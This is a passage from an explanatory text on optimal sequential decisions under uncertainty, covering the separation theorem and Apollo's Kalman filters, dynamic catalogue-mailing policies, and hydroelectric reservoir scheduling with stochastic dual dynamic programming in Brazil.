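In that example the decision maker simply applied the old gain to the estimate. This is the best possible policy. The reason is that actions have no effect on the estimation error. An action adds the same known amount to the true state and to the prediction, so it cancels from the difference between them. If the error before an action is $e$, the error after the next measurement is

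$$(1-g)(e + w) - g v,$$

which doesn't contain $u$. No action can make later estimates better or worse, so there is no reason to act in order to learn.

The expected value of $x^2$ given the measurements is $\hat{x}^2 + \Sigma$, and the decision maker can't change $\Sigma$, so the problem is to minimise the expected total of $\hat{x}^2 + u^2$. The estimate moves to $\hat{x} + u$ plus a random correction with mean zero, whose variance doesn't depend on the action. This is the original regulator problem with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and a different amount of noise, so it has the same gain.

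In the example, hiding the state raises the long-run cost per stage from 1.618 to 2.236. Applying the same gain to the raw measurements, without a filter, would raise it to 2.618.

Kalman proposed combining the filter with the regulator in 1960 but didn't fully prove that the combination was optimal. According to Bernhard and Deschamps, Joseph and Tou proved it for discrete stages in 1961, and Wonham proved a more general result in continuous time in 1968. The result is usually called the *separation theorem* because one engineer can design the filter without knowing the costs while another designs the regulator without knowing the noise.

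Separation means that the estimator can be designed independently of the controller and that the action depends on its estimate. Certainty equivalence also requires the action to be the one that would be best if the estimate were exact. Deyst's spacecraft has separation but not certainty equivalence. Its filter works the same way whatever the corrections are, but its controllers leave a small estimated miss alone, whereas they would correct a known miss in full at once. Witsenhausen's counterexample shows that even linear dynamics and quadratic costs don't guarantee these properties if two decision makers have different information.

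Most real systems are not linear. The usual approach is to plan a path as if there were no uncertainty, then use the regulator and filter to correct small deviations from it. George Schmidt's *Closed-Loop Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (1970) gives an example in which a controller has to raise a quantity from 0 to 1 in ten units of time without knowing how quickly the quantity decays. With the usual method, the objective being minimized is 24% higher than with a plan that takes the uncertainty into account from the start, and the mean squared final error is nearly twice as large. An error in the assumed decay rate matters more the longer the quantity stays high, so the better plan keeps the quantity low for longer, even though this takes more control effort.

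### What Apollo used

Apollo is the most famous application of Kalman's work. Bernhard and Deschamps write that the programme used both the filter and the control theory extensively, through a computer program for designing controllers. The filter's use in navigation is well documented, but accounts of Apollo's control systems contain much less evidence for extensive use of optimal control.

Work on the filter began at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where Smith, Schmidt and McGee adapted it to a spacecraft flying around the moon (*Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, 1962). *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) describes the Ames work as the filter's first publicly known application. Stanley Schmidt also pointed out Kalman's paper to Richard Battin at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory,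 which designed Apollo's onboard navigation.

Battin (1961), in *A Statistical Optimizing Navigation Procedure for Space Flight*, derived a similar estimator from least squares. At each decision point, the spacecraft takes a measurement, corrects its course or does nothing. A correction is a matrix multiplied by the estimated deviation, as in the separation theorem. However, Battin computes this matrix from the geometry of the orbit so that the correction puts the spacecraft back on a path to its target. Separate tests, with no Bellman equation connecting them, determine whether a measurement is worth making and whether a correction is certain enough to justify restarting the engine.

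Battin and Levine's *Application of Kalman Filtering Techniques to the Apollo Program* (1970) describes the navigation system that flew. It is a chapter of *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering*, a textbook from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group. An astronaut used a sextant to measure the angle between a star and a landmark or horizon, and the computer compared it with the predicted angle. Gravity makes the motion nonlinear, so the computer predicted the path from the full equations of motion and used linear formulas only for the errors. In lunar orbit, the state grew from six numbers to nine because the landmark's exact position was also unknown. Rounding errors could have produced a negative variance, which is meaningless, so the computer stored a square root of the covariance matrix instead.

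Even for navigation, Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the moon, relied primarily on ground tracking and used the onboard system, including its filter, as a check and a backup. In *The Evolution of Flight Control of the Apollo Mission*, Faget recalls that controllers compared the two sets of data before and after every manoeuvre. The lunar module's backup guidance system also had a Kalman filter. Eckelkamp, Blucker and Pines (1968) checked its equations for NASA in *Verification of the Kalman Filter Equations Used in the LM AGS*.

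The autopilots, which controlled where the spacecraft pointed, worked differently. According to *Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems* (Hoag, 1969), they estimated the rate of rotation by predicting it from thruster firings and correcting the prediction with measured angles, much as a Kalman filter does. But the control laws it describes are not linear-quadratic regulators. In coasting flight, the computer waited until the error in angle or rate passed a set limit, then scheduled two firings to bring both errors to zero. For the lunar module's descent, engineers devised a rule that swivelled the engine to remove the errors in the shortest possible time.

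The Apollo 11 software contains a file called KALMAN_FILTER, which ibiblio's *Source Code* (2009) reproduces. The file is part of the lunar module's autopilot and calculates the torque from recent thruster firings for use in the rate estimate. It contains no optimal control law, though engineers may have used Kalman's control theory in design studies on the ground.

### Fuel, limits and quadratic costs

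The regulator can be a poor model of a spacecraft. A linear rule calls for some action whenever the deviation isn't exactly zero, but Apollo's thrusters were either on or off, and their shortest firing lasted 14 milliseconds.

Quadratic costs also misrepresent fuel use. Two velocity changes of 1 m/s use about as much propellant as one of 2 m/s, but their quadratic costs are 2 and 4. The regulator therefore tends to make many small corrections rather than one large one, even when this saves no fuel. Deyst avoided this by using the size of the velocity change itself as the cost.

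A quadratic cost also can't express a hard limit, because it penalizes large actions but never rules them out. Suppose that in the one-variable example the action can't exceed 1 in either direction. With one stage left, and leaving out the noise constant, the cost-to-go is still $1.5x^2$ for deviations up to 2, but beyond that it is $2x^2 - 2|x| + 2$. A single weight no longer describes the cost-to-go, and further backward steps add more pieces.

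Noise then affects the best action as well. With two stages left and a deviation of 1.2, the best action is −0.72 without noise and −0.8 if each disturbance is +3 or −3 with equal probability. A large disturbance could leave a deviation too big for the last action to correct properly, so it is better to correct more beforehand.

Limits on the state cause similar trouble. A capsule returning from the moon had to enter the atmosphere through a narrow corridor. As Faget explains, it would skip back into space if it came in too high and exceed its limits on heat or load if it came in too low. A quadratic cost assigns nearly the same penalty to an error just inside the edge of the corridor as to one just outside it.

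For this reason, people who use the method often treat the costs as adjustable. They choose weights, look at the resulting behaviour and change the weights until they are satisfied. Bernhard and Deschamps describe the same practice in economics, where a model of the Italian economy had 20 state variables and three or four policy instruments. The resulting policy is optimal for the chosen weights, which are a matter of judgement.

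## Mailing catalogues: decisions without an end date

A mail-order firm decides every few weeks which customers should get its next catalogue, and has no last mailing to work backwards from. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) reports that firms usually treat each mailing on its own and send the catalogue to anyone whose expected order covers its cost. This ignores the orders that a catalogue may bring in months later. American firms mailed almost 17 billion catalogues in 2000, and printing and mailing made up almost a quarter of their costs, according to *Constructing Learning Models from Data* (Sun, 2003).

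Suppose a firm has two types of customer, active and lapsed, with the following prospects:

| Customer | Action | Expected profit this period | Chance of being active next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | mail | 5 | 0.8 |
| Active | don't mail | 3 | 0.5 |
| Lapsed | mail | −1 | 0.2 |
| Lapsed | don't mail | 0 | 0 |

A short-sighted firm mails only its active customers, because mailing a lapsed customer loses 1. Whether that loss is worth taking depends on how much more an active customer is worth than a lapsed one, and that difference depends on what the firm does in every later period.

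### Discounting

If the firm mailed everyone forever, half its customers would be active in the long run, and it would earn an average of 2 per customer per period. Its total earnings would be infinite, but they would also be infinite if it earned half as much per period, so totals can't rank such policies.

*Discounting* makes the totals finite by multiplying a profit $t$ periods from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 5 counts as 4.5 if it comes next period and 1.74 if it comes in ten periods. The profit in any period is at most 5, so no policy can be worth more than 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The discount factor may represent interest, here about 11% per period, or the chance that the process survives each stage, as in the gold-mining problem.

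As in Bellman's equation for endless processes, the value of a state doesn't depend on the stage. With discounting, the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

With discounting, the equation has exactly one solution instead of many. The proof starts with two guesses at $V$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, each substituted into the right-hand side. For a given state and action, the immediate profit is the same for both guesses, and the average future values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every action, the two maxima also differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.

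Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks differences in this way a *contraction*. The equation has at most one solution. If it had two, putting them into the right-hand side would leave both unchanged but also shrink the difference between them by a tenth, so the difference must be zero. A solution exists because repeating the operation from any starting guess produces smaller and smaller changes, and the values settle at numbers that satisfy the equation.

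### Improving the short-sighted rule

Ronald Howard published *policy iteration* in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. The method alternates between calculating what a policy is worth and using the result to improve it. Simester and colleagues, citing Howard's later recollections, say the idea that catalogue firms might profit from looking further ahead also dates from 1960.

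Under the short-sighted rule, a lapsed customer is worth 0. An active customer brings in 5 now and stays active with probability 0.8, so

$$V(\text{active}) = 5 + 0.9 \times 0.8\, V(\text{active}) = 17.86.$$

The firm now asks whether a different action for one period, followed by the old rule, would be worth more. Mailing a lapsed customer costs 1 and brings a 20% chance of a customer worth 17.86 next period, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 17.86 = 2.21. That is better than 0. For active customers, mailing is still better, at 17.86 against 11.04. The improved policy therefore mails everyone, and its values satisfy two equations:

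$$V(\text{active}) = 5 + 0.72\,V(\text{active}) + 0.18\,V(\text{lapsed}),$$

$$V(\text{lapsed}) = -1 + 0.18\,V(\text{active}) + 0.72\,V(\text{lapsed}).$$

The solution is 26.52 for an active customer and 13.48 for a lapsed one. With these values, not mailing would bring the firm only 21.00 and 12.13, so the firm can't do better by changing its action. The values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, and the policy is optimal.

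| Policy | Value of an active customer | Value of a lapsed customer |
|---|---|---|
| Mail nobody | 5.45 | 0 |
| Mail lapsed customers only | 5.34 | −0.14 |
| Mail active customers only | 17.86 | 0 |
| Mail everyone | 26.52 | 13.48 |

The two decisions depend on each other. Mailing lapsed customers loses a little money if the firm doesn't mail them again once they return, but considerably raises the value of both types of customer if it does. If the firm starts by mailing nobody, the first policy improvement gives the short-sighted rule and the second gives the best policy.

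An improvement never lowers the value of any state, for the same reason that the totals never fall in Bellman's approximation in policy space. Because there are finitely many policies, the process must stop, and it can stop only at a solution of the Bellman equation.

In this example, the short-sighted rule is optimal for any discount factor below 0.556, because the firm then values later orders too little to pay for reviving lapsed customers.

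### Value iteration and linear programming

*Value iteration* is the usual name for what Bellman called approximation in function space. Starting from a guess of zero, round $n$ gives the best discounted total over $n$ periods:

| Round | Active | Lapsed | Mail lapsed customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 8.60 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 11.19 | 0.55 | yes |
| 10 | 19.75 | 6.74 | yes |
| 30 | 25.70 | 12.66 | yes |
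| Limit | 26.52 | 13.48 | yes |

The right policy appears in the third round, but the values take 72 rounds to come within 0.01 of the limit. If a round changes no value by more than $\delta$, every value is within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the limit, which is $9\delta$ here, so we can bound the error without knowing the limit. Each round takes little computation. Policy iteration needs far fewer rounds, but each one requires solving as many simultaneous equations as there are states.

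The third method turns the problem into a *linear program*, which means minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The firm looks for the smallest possible $V(\text{active}) + V(\text{lapsed})$ such that each value is at least as large as the total for each action:

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

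Applying the Bellman equation to values that satisfy all these inequalities never raises them, and applying it repeatedly brings them to the true values. So none of them can be below its true value, and the smallest possible sum, 40, is the sum of the true values. There is one variable per state and one inequality per action in each state, so this example has two variables and four inequalities.

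Dantzig's *simplex method* solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities allow. In the dual, an equivalent version of the firm's program, every corner is a policy, and each step changes the action in one state. Policy iteration can change the actions in all states at once.

### How long the calculation can take

An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic operations is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, here the number of states and actions, however many digits the profits and probabilities have. Value iteration is not strongly polynomial if the firm needs an exactly optimal policy. Suppose the firm can either sell a customer's details for 8.99 today or keep the customer, who will bring in 1 in every later period. Keeping the customer is worth 9, but value iteration starting from zero selects the sale for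 the first 65 rounds. At a price of 8.9999, it selects the sale for 109 rounds, and each further 9 in the price adds about 22 rounds. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) proves that value iteration is strongly polynomial if a nearly optimal policy is good enough.

Policy iteration does better. Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* that both methods have this property for any fixed discount factor. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in all, the number of iterations is at most a constant times

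$$\frac{mn}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, removed the factor $n$ from the bound for policy iteration. The tighter bound is still very loose. For the two types of customer, it gives about 120 iterations, ignoring the constant, although there are only four policies to try.

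The simplex method changes the action in one state at a time, and it can take exponentially many steps if the order is bad, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling discuss in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. Ye's bound applies to Dantzig's rule, which always makes the change with the largest immediate gain.

The weak point of these bounds is the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ but a million when $\gamma = 0.999999$, which has only six decimal digits. Post and Ye removed this factor for problems without chance in *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would remove it for all problems with chance, but finding one was still an open problem in February 2026, when Natura published *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*.

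OpenAI released such an algorithm on November 24, 2026. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial algorithms, beginning with Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, may need more operations when the numbers have more digits. The new result removes this dependence for every linear program, including the firm's problem. With the new algorithm, the number of operations needed to find an exactly optimal policy has a polynomial bound that depends on neither the discount factor nor the number of digits. The result doesn't make policy iteration itself any faster when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

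OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of such a region. Huiberts points out that a simplex method that moves strictly from corner to corner therefore can't be polynomial for all linear programs. This obstacle doesn't apply to discounted decision problems. Changing the action in each state at most once can turn any policy into any other, so with 1,000 states a path of at most 1,000 steps always exists, though the simplex method may not find it.

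Hansen and colleagues' bound also covers games in which two opponents take turns and chance plays a part. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for these games alongside the linear-programming results.

### Turning customers into states

For a real firm, solving the model is easier than building it. Simester and colleagues found policy iteration fast enough for a model with 1,000 states, but they had to construct the states and estimate every profit and probability from past mailings.

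The data came from a women's clothing company with records of about 1.73 million customers and 133 mailings over six years. With the company's help, the researchers chose 13 variables. Seven described a customer's purchases, including the time since the last order, the number of orders and their average size. Two measured how many catalogues the customer had received, with more weight on recent ones. Three described the season, and the last was the time until the next mailing. With just ten values for each variable, there would be ten trillion states, nearly all of them empty.

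About 28% of catalogue firms instead grouped customers by their chance of responding to the next catalogue. This suits a short-sighted policy, but a newcomer and a long-standing customer may be equally likely to order now and still differ in how a catalogue affects their later orders. Simester and colleagues therefore grouped customers by long-term value, in three steps:

1. They took a random sample of 100,000 customers and fitted a quadratic formula that estimates, from the 13 variables, a customer's discounted future profit under the existing policy.
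2. They took the group with the largest total variation in these estimates and cut it in two through its centre, across the direction in which value rose fastest.
3. They repeated the second step until they had 500 states for customers who had bought within the last three years and 500 for the rest.

The researchers used the formula only to draw the boundaries, though other methods use a fitted formula in place of the table of values. They optimised the policy only for the 500 active states because the company had information about inactive customers that the researchers lacked.

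For each active state and each action, they calculated the average profit and the proportion of customers who moved to each of the other states. They counted each order in the period when it arrived, whichever catalogue it came from, because the company couldn't link about 15% of purchases to a particular catalogue. With two actions, 500 states and 1,000 possible next states, they had a million probabilities to estimate. Even in 82 million observations, 80% of these transitions never occurred.

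### Why estimated models promise too much

Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the optimisation favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose that in some state mailing and not mailing would each earn 10, and that each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. If the same happens in every state, the excess of 0.5 per period adds up to 5 at a discount factor of 0.9. Errors in the probabilities have a similar effect, since the calculation favours actions that seem to lead to valuable states more often than they do.

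A second bias arises even when the policy is fixed, because values are not linear in the probabilities. Under the short-sighted rule, an active customer who stays active with probability 0.8 is worth 17.86. If half of all data samples put that probability at 0.7 and half at 0.9, the computed values are 13.51 and 26.32, which average 19.91 rather than 17.86.

Simester and colleagues saw the effect when they repeated the calculation with less data. At an interest rate of 3% a month, the policy from the full sample appeared to be worth \$74.14 per customer, and the one from a sample of 100,000 customers appeared better, at \$78.31. They then re-evaluated both policies with the records of 100,000 other customers, whose errors were independent, and corrected for the second bias with a formula. The values fell to \$71.16 for the full sample and \$67.76 for the smaller one, compared with \$55.25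 for the company's existing policy. These corrections removed almost half of the smaller sample's apparent gain over the existing policy.

The corrected values for the full sample show how much depends on the discount factor:

| Monthly interest rate | Existing policy | Computed policy | Customers mailed under computed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | \$11.14 | \$11.88 | 21% |
| 5% | \$35.13 | \$40.40 | 64% |
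| 3% | \$55.25 | \$71.16 | 73% |
| 0.87% | \$140.45 | \$248.81 | 76% |

The company was mailing 59% of its active customers each time. At a discount rate of 15% a month, the future counts for little, and the computed policy mails far fewer people for a small gain. At 0.87% a month, or roughly 10% a year, the computed policy mails more people and is worth an estimated 77% more than the existing policy.

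### Sixty thousand customers

The researchers and the company then tested the policy on 60,000 randomly selected customers who had bought something within the last three years. The test ran for six months and 12 mailings. They split the customers into three groups of about 20,000 by estimated value, with boundaries at \$24 and \$71, and randomly assigned the customers in each group to the computed policy or the existing one. They used an interest rate of 3% a month, following the company's guidance. Because time was short, they tested the policy from the smaller sample.

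The table shows how customers under the computed policy compared with the others, with the model's prediction in brackets:

| | Low-value | Moderate-value | High-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit during the test | −96% (−56%) | 0% (−2%) | −26% (0%) |
| Estimated value of customers at the end | +27% (+22%) | +14% (+7%) | −15% (+5%) |
| Total | +7% (+11%) | +10% (+5%) | −16% (+3%) |

The model forecast that mailing low-value customers more often would cost money at first, although it underestimated how much. Simester and colleagues found the results for the low and moderate groups reassuring. But they measured only the profits in the first row, and the computed policy didn't increase those in any group. All the gains are in the second row, which relies on the model's own estimate of what customers would spend later. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and had no data on later profits.

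The policy failed for the high-value group because it sent these customers fewer catalogues, and the lost sales outweighed the savings. The company had previously mailed them more than 85% of the time, so there was little evidence of what would happen if it didn't, and almost all of that evidence came from nine of the 108 mailing dates used for estimation. An action with few observations has the least reliable estimate, so chance is more likely to make it look better than it is.

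Results recovered somewhat in the last four weeks, when the firm sent the high-value customers on the new policy 20% fewer catalogues than the others and earned over 2% more from them, before mailing costs. This is encouraging, but the period is short and was chosen after the results were known.

A larger sample would not correct every error of this kind. Sun's thesis describes an "attribution error" that arises when the company knew something about its customers that the state leaves out. For example, a state might include both loyal customers, who bring in 10 whether or not they get a catalogue, and casual ones, who bring in 2 either way. If the company has mailed only the loyal customers, the data show 10 with a catalogue and 2 without, so the model estimates that a catalogue adds 8. Checking the result on other customers from the same records would reproduce the error.

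One remedy is to run the new policy, collect fresh data and estimate the model again. Sun shows that this process can settle on a policy that keeps looking best in the data it generates, but that there may be several such policies, with very different profits. Unlike in the linear-quadratic problem, where actions could not affect the quality of later estimates, the company learns about an action only by taking it. Simester and colleagues therefore recommend varying the mailings to its most valuable customers to find out how they respond to not receiving a catalogue.

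Customers may also notice that the company has changed its policy. The model assumes that customers in a given state will behave as customers in that state always have, even if the pattern of mailings changes. Füsun Gönül and Mengze Shi had avoided this assumption in 1998 by modelling customers who know the mailing policy and plan their purchases around it. Their approach can predict responses to policies that no firm has tried, but the computation becomes very difficult with more than two state variables.

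After the test, the clothing company was keen to use the model for its less valuable customers but preferred to keep its existing policy for the best ones.

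## Running reservoirs: too many states to list

During the Second World War, Pierre Massé, a hydroelectric engineer in the Pyrenees, had to decide how much water to take from the reservoirs each month. The alternative source of electricity was coal, which was extremely scarce. Releasing water saved coal immediately, but keeping it might save more later, depending on rain and demand that nobody could predict. A reservoir resembles the storekeeper's stock, except that deliveries are random as well as demand.

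Klein describes Massé's rule as comparing the value of releasing one more unit of water with the value it would have, on average, if kept in the reservoir. The manager should release more water if the first value is higher and less if the second is higher. At the best release, these marginal values are equal.

According to a chapter in the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, writers usually credit Massé with first treating reservoirs as a sequential decision problem, in 1946. Researchers computed optimal policies for a single reservoir about a decade later. In *Résolution de problèmes d'optimisation dynamique par programmation dynamique marginaliste* (1981), Meslier and Sandrin report that they had used Massé's method on reservoirs for many years but thought it had attracted little attention elsewhere.

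### The value of stored water

Suppose a power system needs 10 units of energy in each of two seasons. Coal plants can supply up to 4 units per season at a cost of 20 per unit, and oil plants can supply any amount at 60 per unit. The reservoir starts with 9 units of water. Before the second season it receives 2 or 6 more, with equal probability, and the operator learns the amount before choosing the second release. Water left at the end is worthless.

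The second season's cost depends on how much water the operator keeps:

| Water kept | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the inflow is 2 | 320 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Cost if the inflow is 6 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | 200 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The last row is the cost-to-go. It falls by 40 for each of the first 4 units kept and by 10 for each of the next 4. In the first season, each of the first 6 units released replaces oil and saves 60, and each of the next 4 replaces coal and saves 20. The operator should therefore release 6 units and keep 3, for an expected total cost of 160. Releasing all 9 would cut the first season's cost from 80 to 20 but raise the expected total to 220.

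In general, let $d$ be the demand, $W$ the available water, $u$ the release, $c$ the cost of thermal generation (coal and oil in the example) and $J$ the cost-to-go. The operator minimises $c(d-u) + J(W-u)$. If both functions are smooth, the best release satisfies

$$c'(d-u) = -J'(W-u).$$

The left side is the thermal cost saved now by the last unit of water released. The right side is the *water value*, the slope of the cost-to-go with its sign reversed. In the example, costs change in steps, so the two values cross without being exactly equal.

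The water value can also set the price of electricity. If first-season demand rises slightly, the operator meets the increase with water worth 40, because the coal plants are already at full output and oil costs 60. The market price is then 40, although no plant has a fuel cost of 40.

### Three kinds of growth

A cost-to-go table for one reservoir is short. But if each reservoir has 20 possible levels, five have 3.2 million combinations of levels and ten have about 10 trillion. This is the curse of dimensionality, which slow deliveries also cause for the storekeeper. Bellman used the phrase in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. In *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961), he described the problem as a malediction that had plagued scientists from the earliest days.

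The work also grows with the numbers of actions and random outcomes. With 5 possible releases and 3 possible inflows at each of ten reservoirs, there are about 9.8 million combined actions and 59,049 combined inflows. A single stage would require about 6 × 10²⁴ evaluations. Inflows to neighbouring rivers tend to rise and fall together, so an operator can leave out many combinations of inflows. States are harder to leave out, because an operator can fill one reservoir while emptying another.

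### Cuts instead of tables

Pereira and Pinto proposed *stochastic dual dynamic programming* (SDDP) in 1991. Füllner and Rebennack explain in *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants* (2025) that Pereira and Pinto wanted a more efficient way to run Brazil's power system than dynamic programming with tables.

The method relies on the cost-to-go being convex. It is convex in the example because each further unit of stored water saves no more than the one before, and it is convex whenever each stage is a linear program. Extending any straight piece of a convex graph in both directions gives a line that never rises above the graph. This line is called a *cut*, and with several reservoirs it becomes a plane. A few cuts therefore give a lower bound on the cost-to-go in every state, including states that nobody has examined.

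Each round of the method has four steps:

1. **Simulate forwards.** Draw some random sequences of inflows. For each sequence, solve the stages in order, using the present cuts in place of the true cost-to-go, and record the storage levels reached.
2. **Solve backwards.** Starting from the last stage, take each recorded storage level and solve a small linear program for every possible inflow. The solution includes *dual values*, which show how much the cost would change with slightly more water in each reservoir.
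3. **Add a cut.** Average the costs and slopes over the inflows, and pass the resulting cut to the stage before.
4. **Update the bound.** Solve the first stage with the new cuts. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the true optimal cost.

If inflow $j$ has probability $p_j$, and the program for that inflow has cost $q_j$ and slope $\beta_j$ at the recorded level $\hat v$, the new cut is

$$J(v) \ge \sum_j p_j \big[\, q_j + \beta_j (v - \hat v) \,\big].$$

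Suppose the reservoir in the example starts with 12 units instead of 9. The only initial cut is that future costs can't be negative, so the first round puts no value on stored water. The operator releases 10 units to cover all demand, and 2 remain. At that level the expected future cost is 120 and the slope is −40, which gives the cut $120 - 40(v-2)$, or $200 - 40v$. The calculation continues as follows:

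| Round | Cut added beforehand | Water kept | Lower bound | True expected cost of this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| 2 | $200 - 40v$ | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | $80 - 10v$ | 4 | 80 | 80 |

In the third round the bound equals the true cost, so keeping 4 units is optimal. The method found this answer from cuts made at 2 and 5, without first calculating the cost-to-go at 4.

### Knowing when to stop

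The last column of that table is easy to calculate for two seasons. But with 20 possible inflows in each of 119 future months, there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible sequences, too many to average over. SDDP estimates the cost of its present policy by averaging simulated costs. This average only estimates an upper bound, and may by chance fall below the true optimum.

Pereira and Pinto's rule was to stop the calculation once the lower bound entered the 95% confidence interval around the simulated average cost. Alexander Shapiro pointed out that a less precise estimate makes this rule easier to satisfy. Suppose the simulated costs average 110 with a standard deviation of 100. With 200 simulations, the interval runs from about 96 to 124, so with a lower bound of 90 the calculation should continue. With only 20 simulations, the interval runs from about 66 to 154, and the calculation would stop at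 the same bound. Shapiro suggested waiting until the upper end of the interval is close to the lower bound. Researchers have also developed ways to calculate guaranteed upper bounds, but these take much more computation.

SDDP does reach an optimal policy eventually. There are only finitely many different cuts, and independent random sampling will sooner or later draw every sequence needed to find the important ones. Füllner and Rebennack stress that this argument is purely theoretical, because in practice most sequences never come up even once. Their comparison of worst cases shows how the work grows:

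| What increases | Exact tables | SDDP with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | in proportion | exponentially |
| Number of state variables | exponentially | exponentially |
| Number of action variables | exponentially | polynomially |
| Number of random outcomes per stage | in proportion | polynomially |

SDDP therefore avoids the growth in actions but not, in the worst case, the growth in states, and it loses the main advantage that tables have when the horizon is long. Each cut depends on the cuts for the next stage, so cuts for early stages may be loose until those for later stages improve, and more stages mean more sequences to search. Choosing the sequences deliberately, for example where an upper and a lower estimate are furthest apart, removes the exponential growth with the number of stages but not with the number of state variables. In practice, SDDP still often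 performs well on large problems because its simulations concentrate on storage levels that a reasonable policy would reach.

The standard method also assumes that random outcomes in different stages are independent. All sequences can then share one cost-to-go per stage, so a cut found in one simulated future is valid in all the others. Real inflows aren't independent, since a dry month often follows another. Modelers usually handle this by adding recent inflows to the state and making the next inflow a linear function of them plus a random term, which preserves convexity but adds dimensions. Decisions to switch plants on or off can destroy convexity, and an ordinary cut might then lie above the true cost.

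### How Brazil uses the method

Hydroelectric plants supplied 57.7% of Brazil's electricity in 2025, according to Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026) in *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*. The country has more than 160 of these plants, and its reservoirs, when full, store enough energy to meet average demand for over three months. Many plants share a river with plants owned by other companies, so the water one company releases becomes another's inflow. Brigatto and colleagues think this is a large part of why Brazil schedules its plants centrally instead of relying on bids.

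The calculation starts with NEWAVE, an SDDP program from the research centre Cepel that plans several years ahead. Its cost-to-go feeds into DECOMP, which plans the shorter term, and a third program, DESSEM, plans the very short term. Diniz (2026), of Cepel, lists scheduling, price-setting and expansion planning among the uses of these models. All three were still in official use when the market operator presented its price calculations for September 2026 (CCEE, 2026). As in the example, the spot price is the cost of meeting one more unit of demand, but official limits kept it between 57.31 and 1,611.04 reais per megawatt-hour in 2026. An error in the water value therefore affects both how the reservoirs are used and what people pay.

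For years NEWAVE reduced the number of states by merging reservoirs. From 2018 it represented the whole country with 12 equivalent reservoirs, measured in energy. A table with 20 levels for each would still have 4 quadrillion states. CPAMP's *NEWAVE Híbrido e Calibração do CVaR* (2024), a report from the official commission on the models, acknowledges that merging treats the reservoirs within each group as if they operated in parallel, ignoring how water passes from one to the next. In a 2023 report, Brazil's federal audit court had also called the merging a simplification and said the authorities should study modelling plants individually.

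Since January 2025, the version used for operations and prices has represented 162 hydroelectric plants individually for the first 12 months of the planning period and merged them after that. Abraceel (2024), the energy traders' association, reported that in a reconstruction of past operations, this hybrid version with new risk settings ended 2023 with 2.2 percentage points more stored energy for the same thermal generation and cost. The agency that plans new power plants still uses the merged version, because in 2024 a model that represented plants individually was too slow for the number of years the agency studies.

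NEWAVE runs for 30 to 50 rounds, stopping within that range once the lower bound has changed by less than 0.1% for six successive rounds. A stable lower bound doesn't prove that the policy is optimal. The results also depend somewhat on the random sample. In Cepel's *Nota Técnica* (2026), the developers propose larger samples and fresh draws of the backward scenarios to make the results less sensitive to the random seed and the scenarios.

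### More weight on dry years

NEWAVE originally minimised expected cost. In a run of dry years, such a policy can leave the reservoirs dangerously low. The authorities therefore added risk aversion in 2013, as CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026) explains. The model now minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,E[C] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C],$$

where $C$ is the total operating cost and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, the conditional value at risk, is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of scenarios. An objective of this kind is no longer a plain expected sum, so its consistency over time needs separate justification.

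The settings have changed several times, according to CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação da aversão ao risco* (2026):

| From | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Weight of a worst-group scenario relative to its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | 1.4 |
| January 2020 | 50% | 35% | 1.35 |
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% | 2.05 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 40% | 3.27 |

In the two-season example, the 2017 settings would give the dry inflow a weight of 70% instead of 50%. With 9 units at the start, the best release would stay the same, but the water value, and therefore the price, would rise from 40 to 48.

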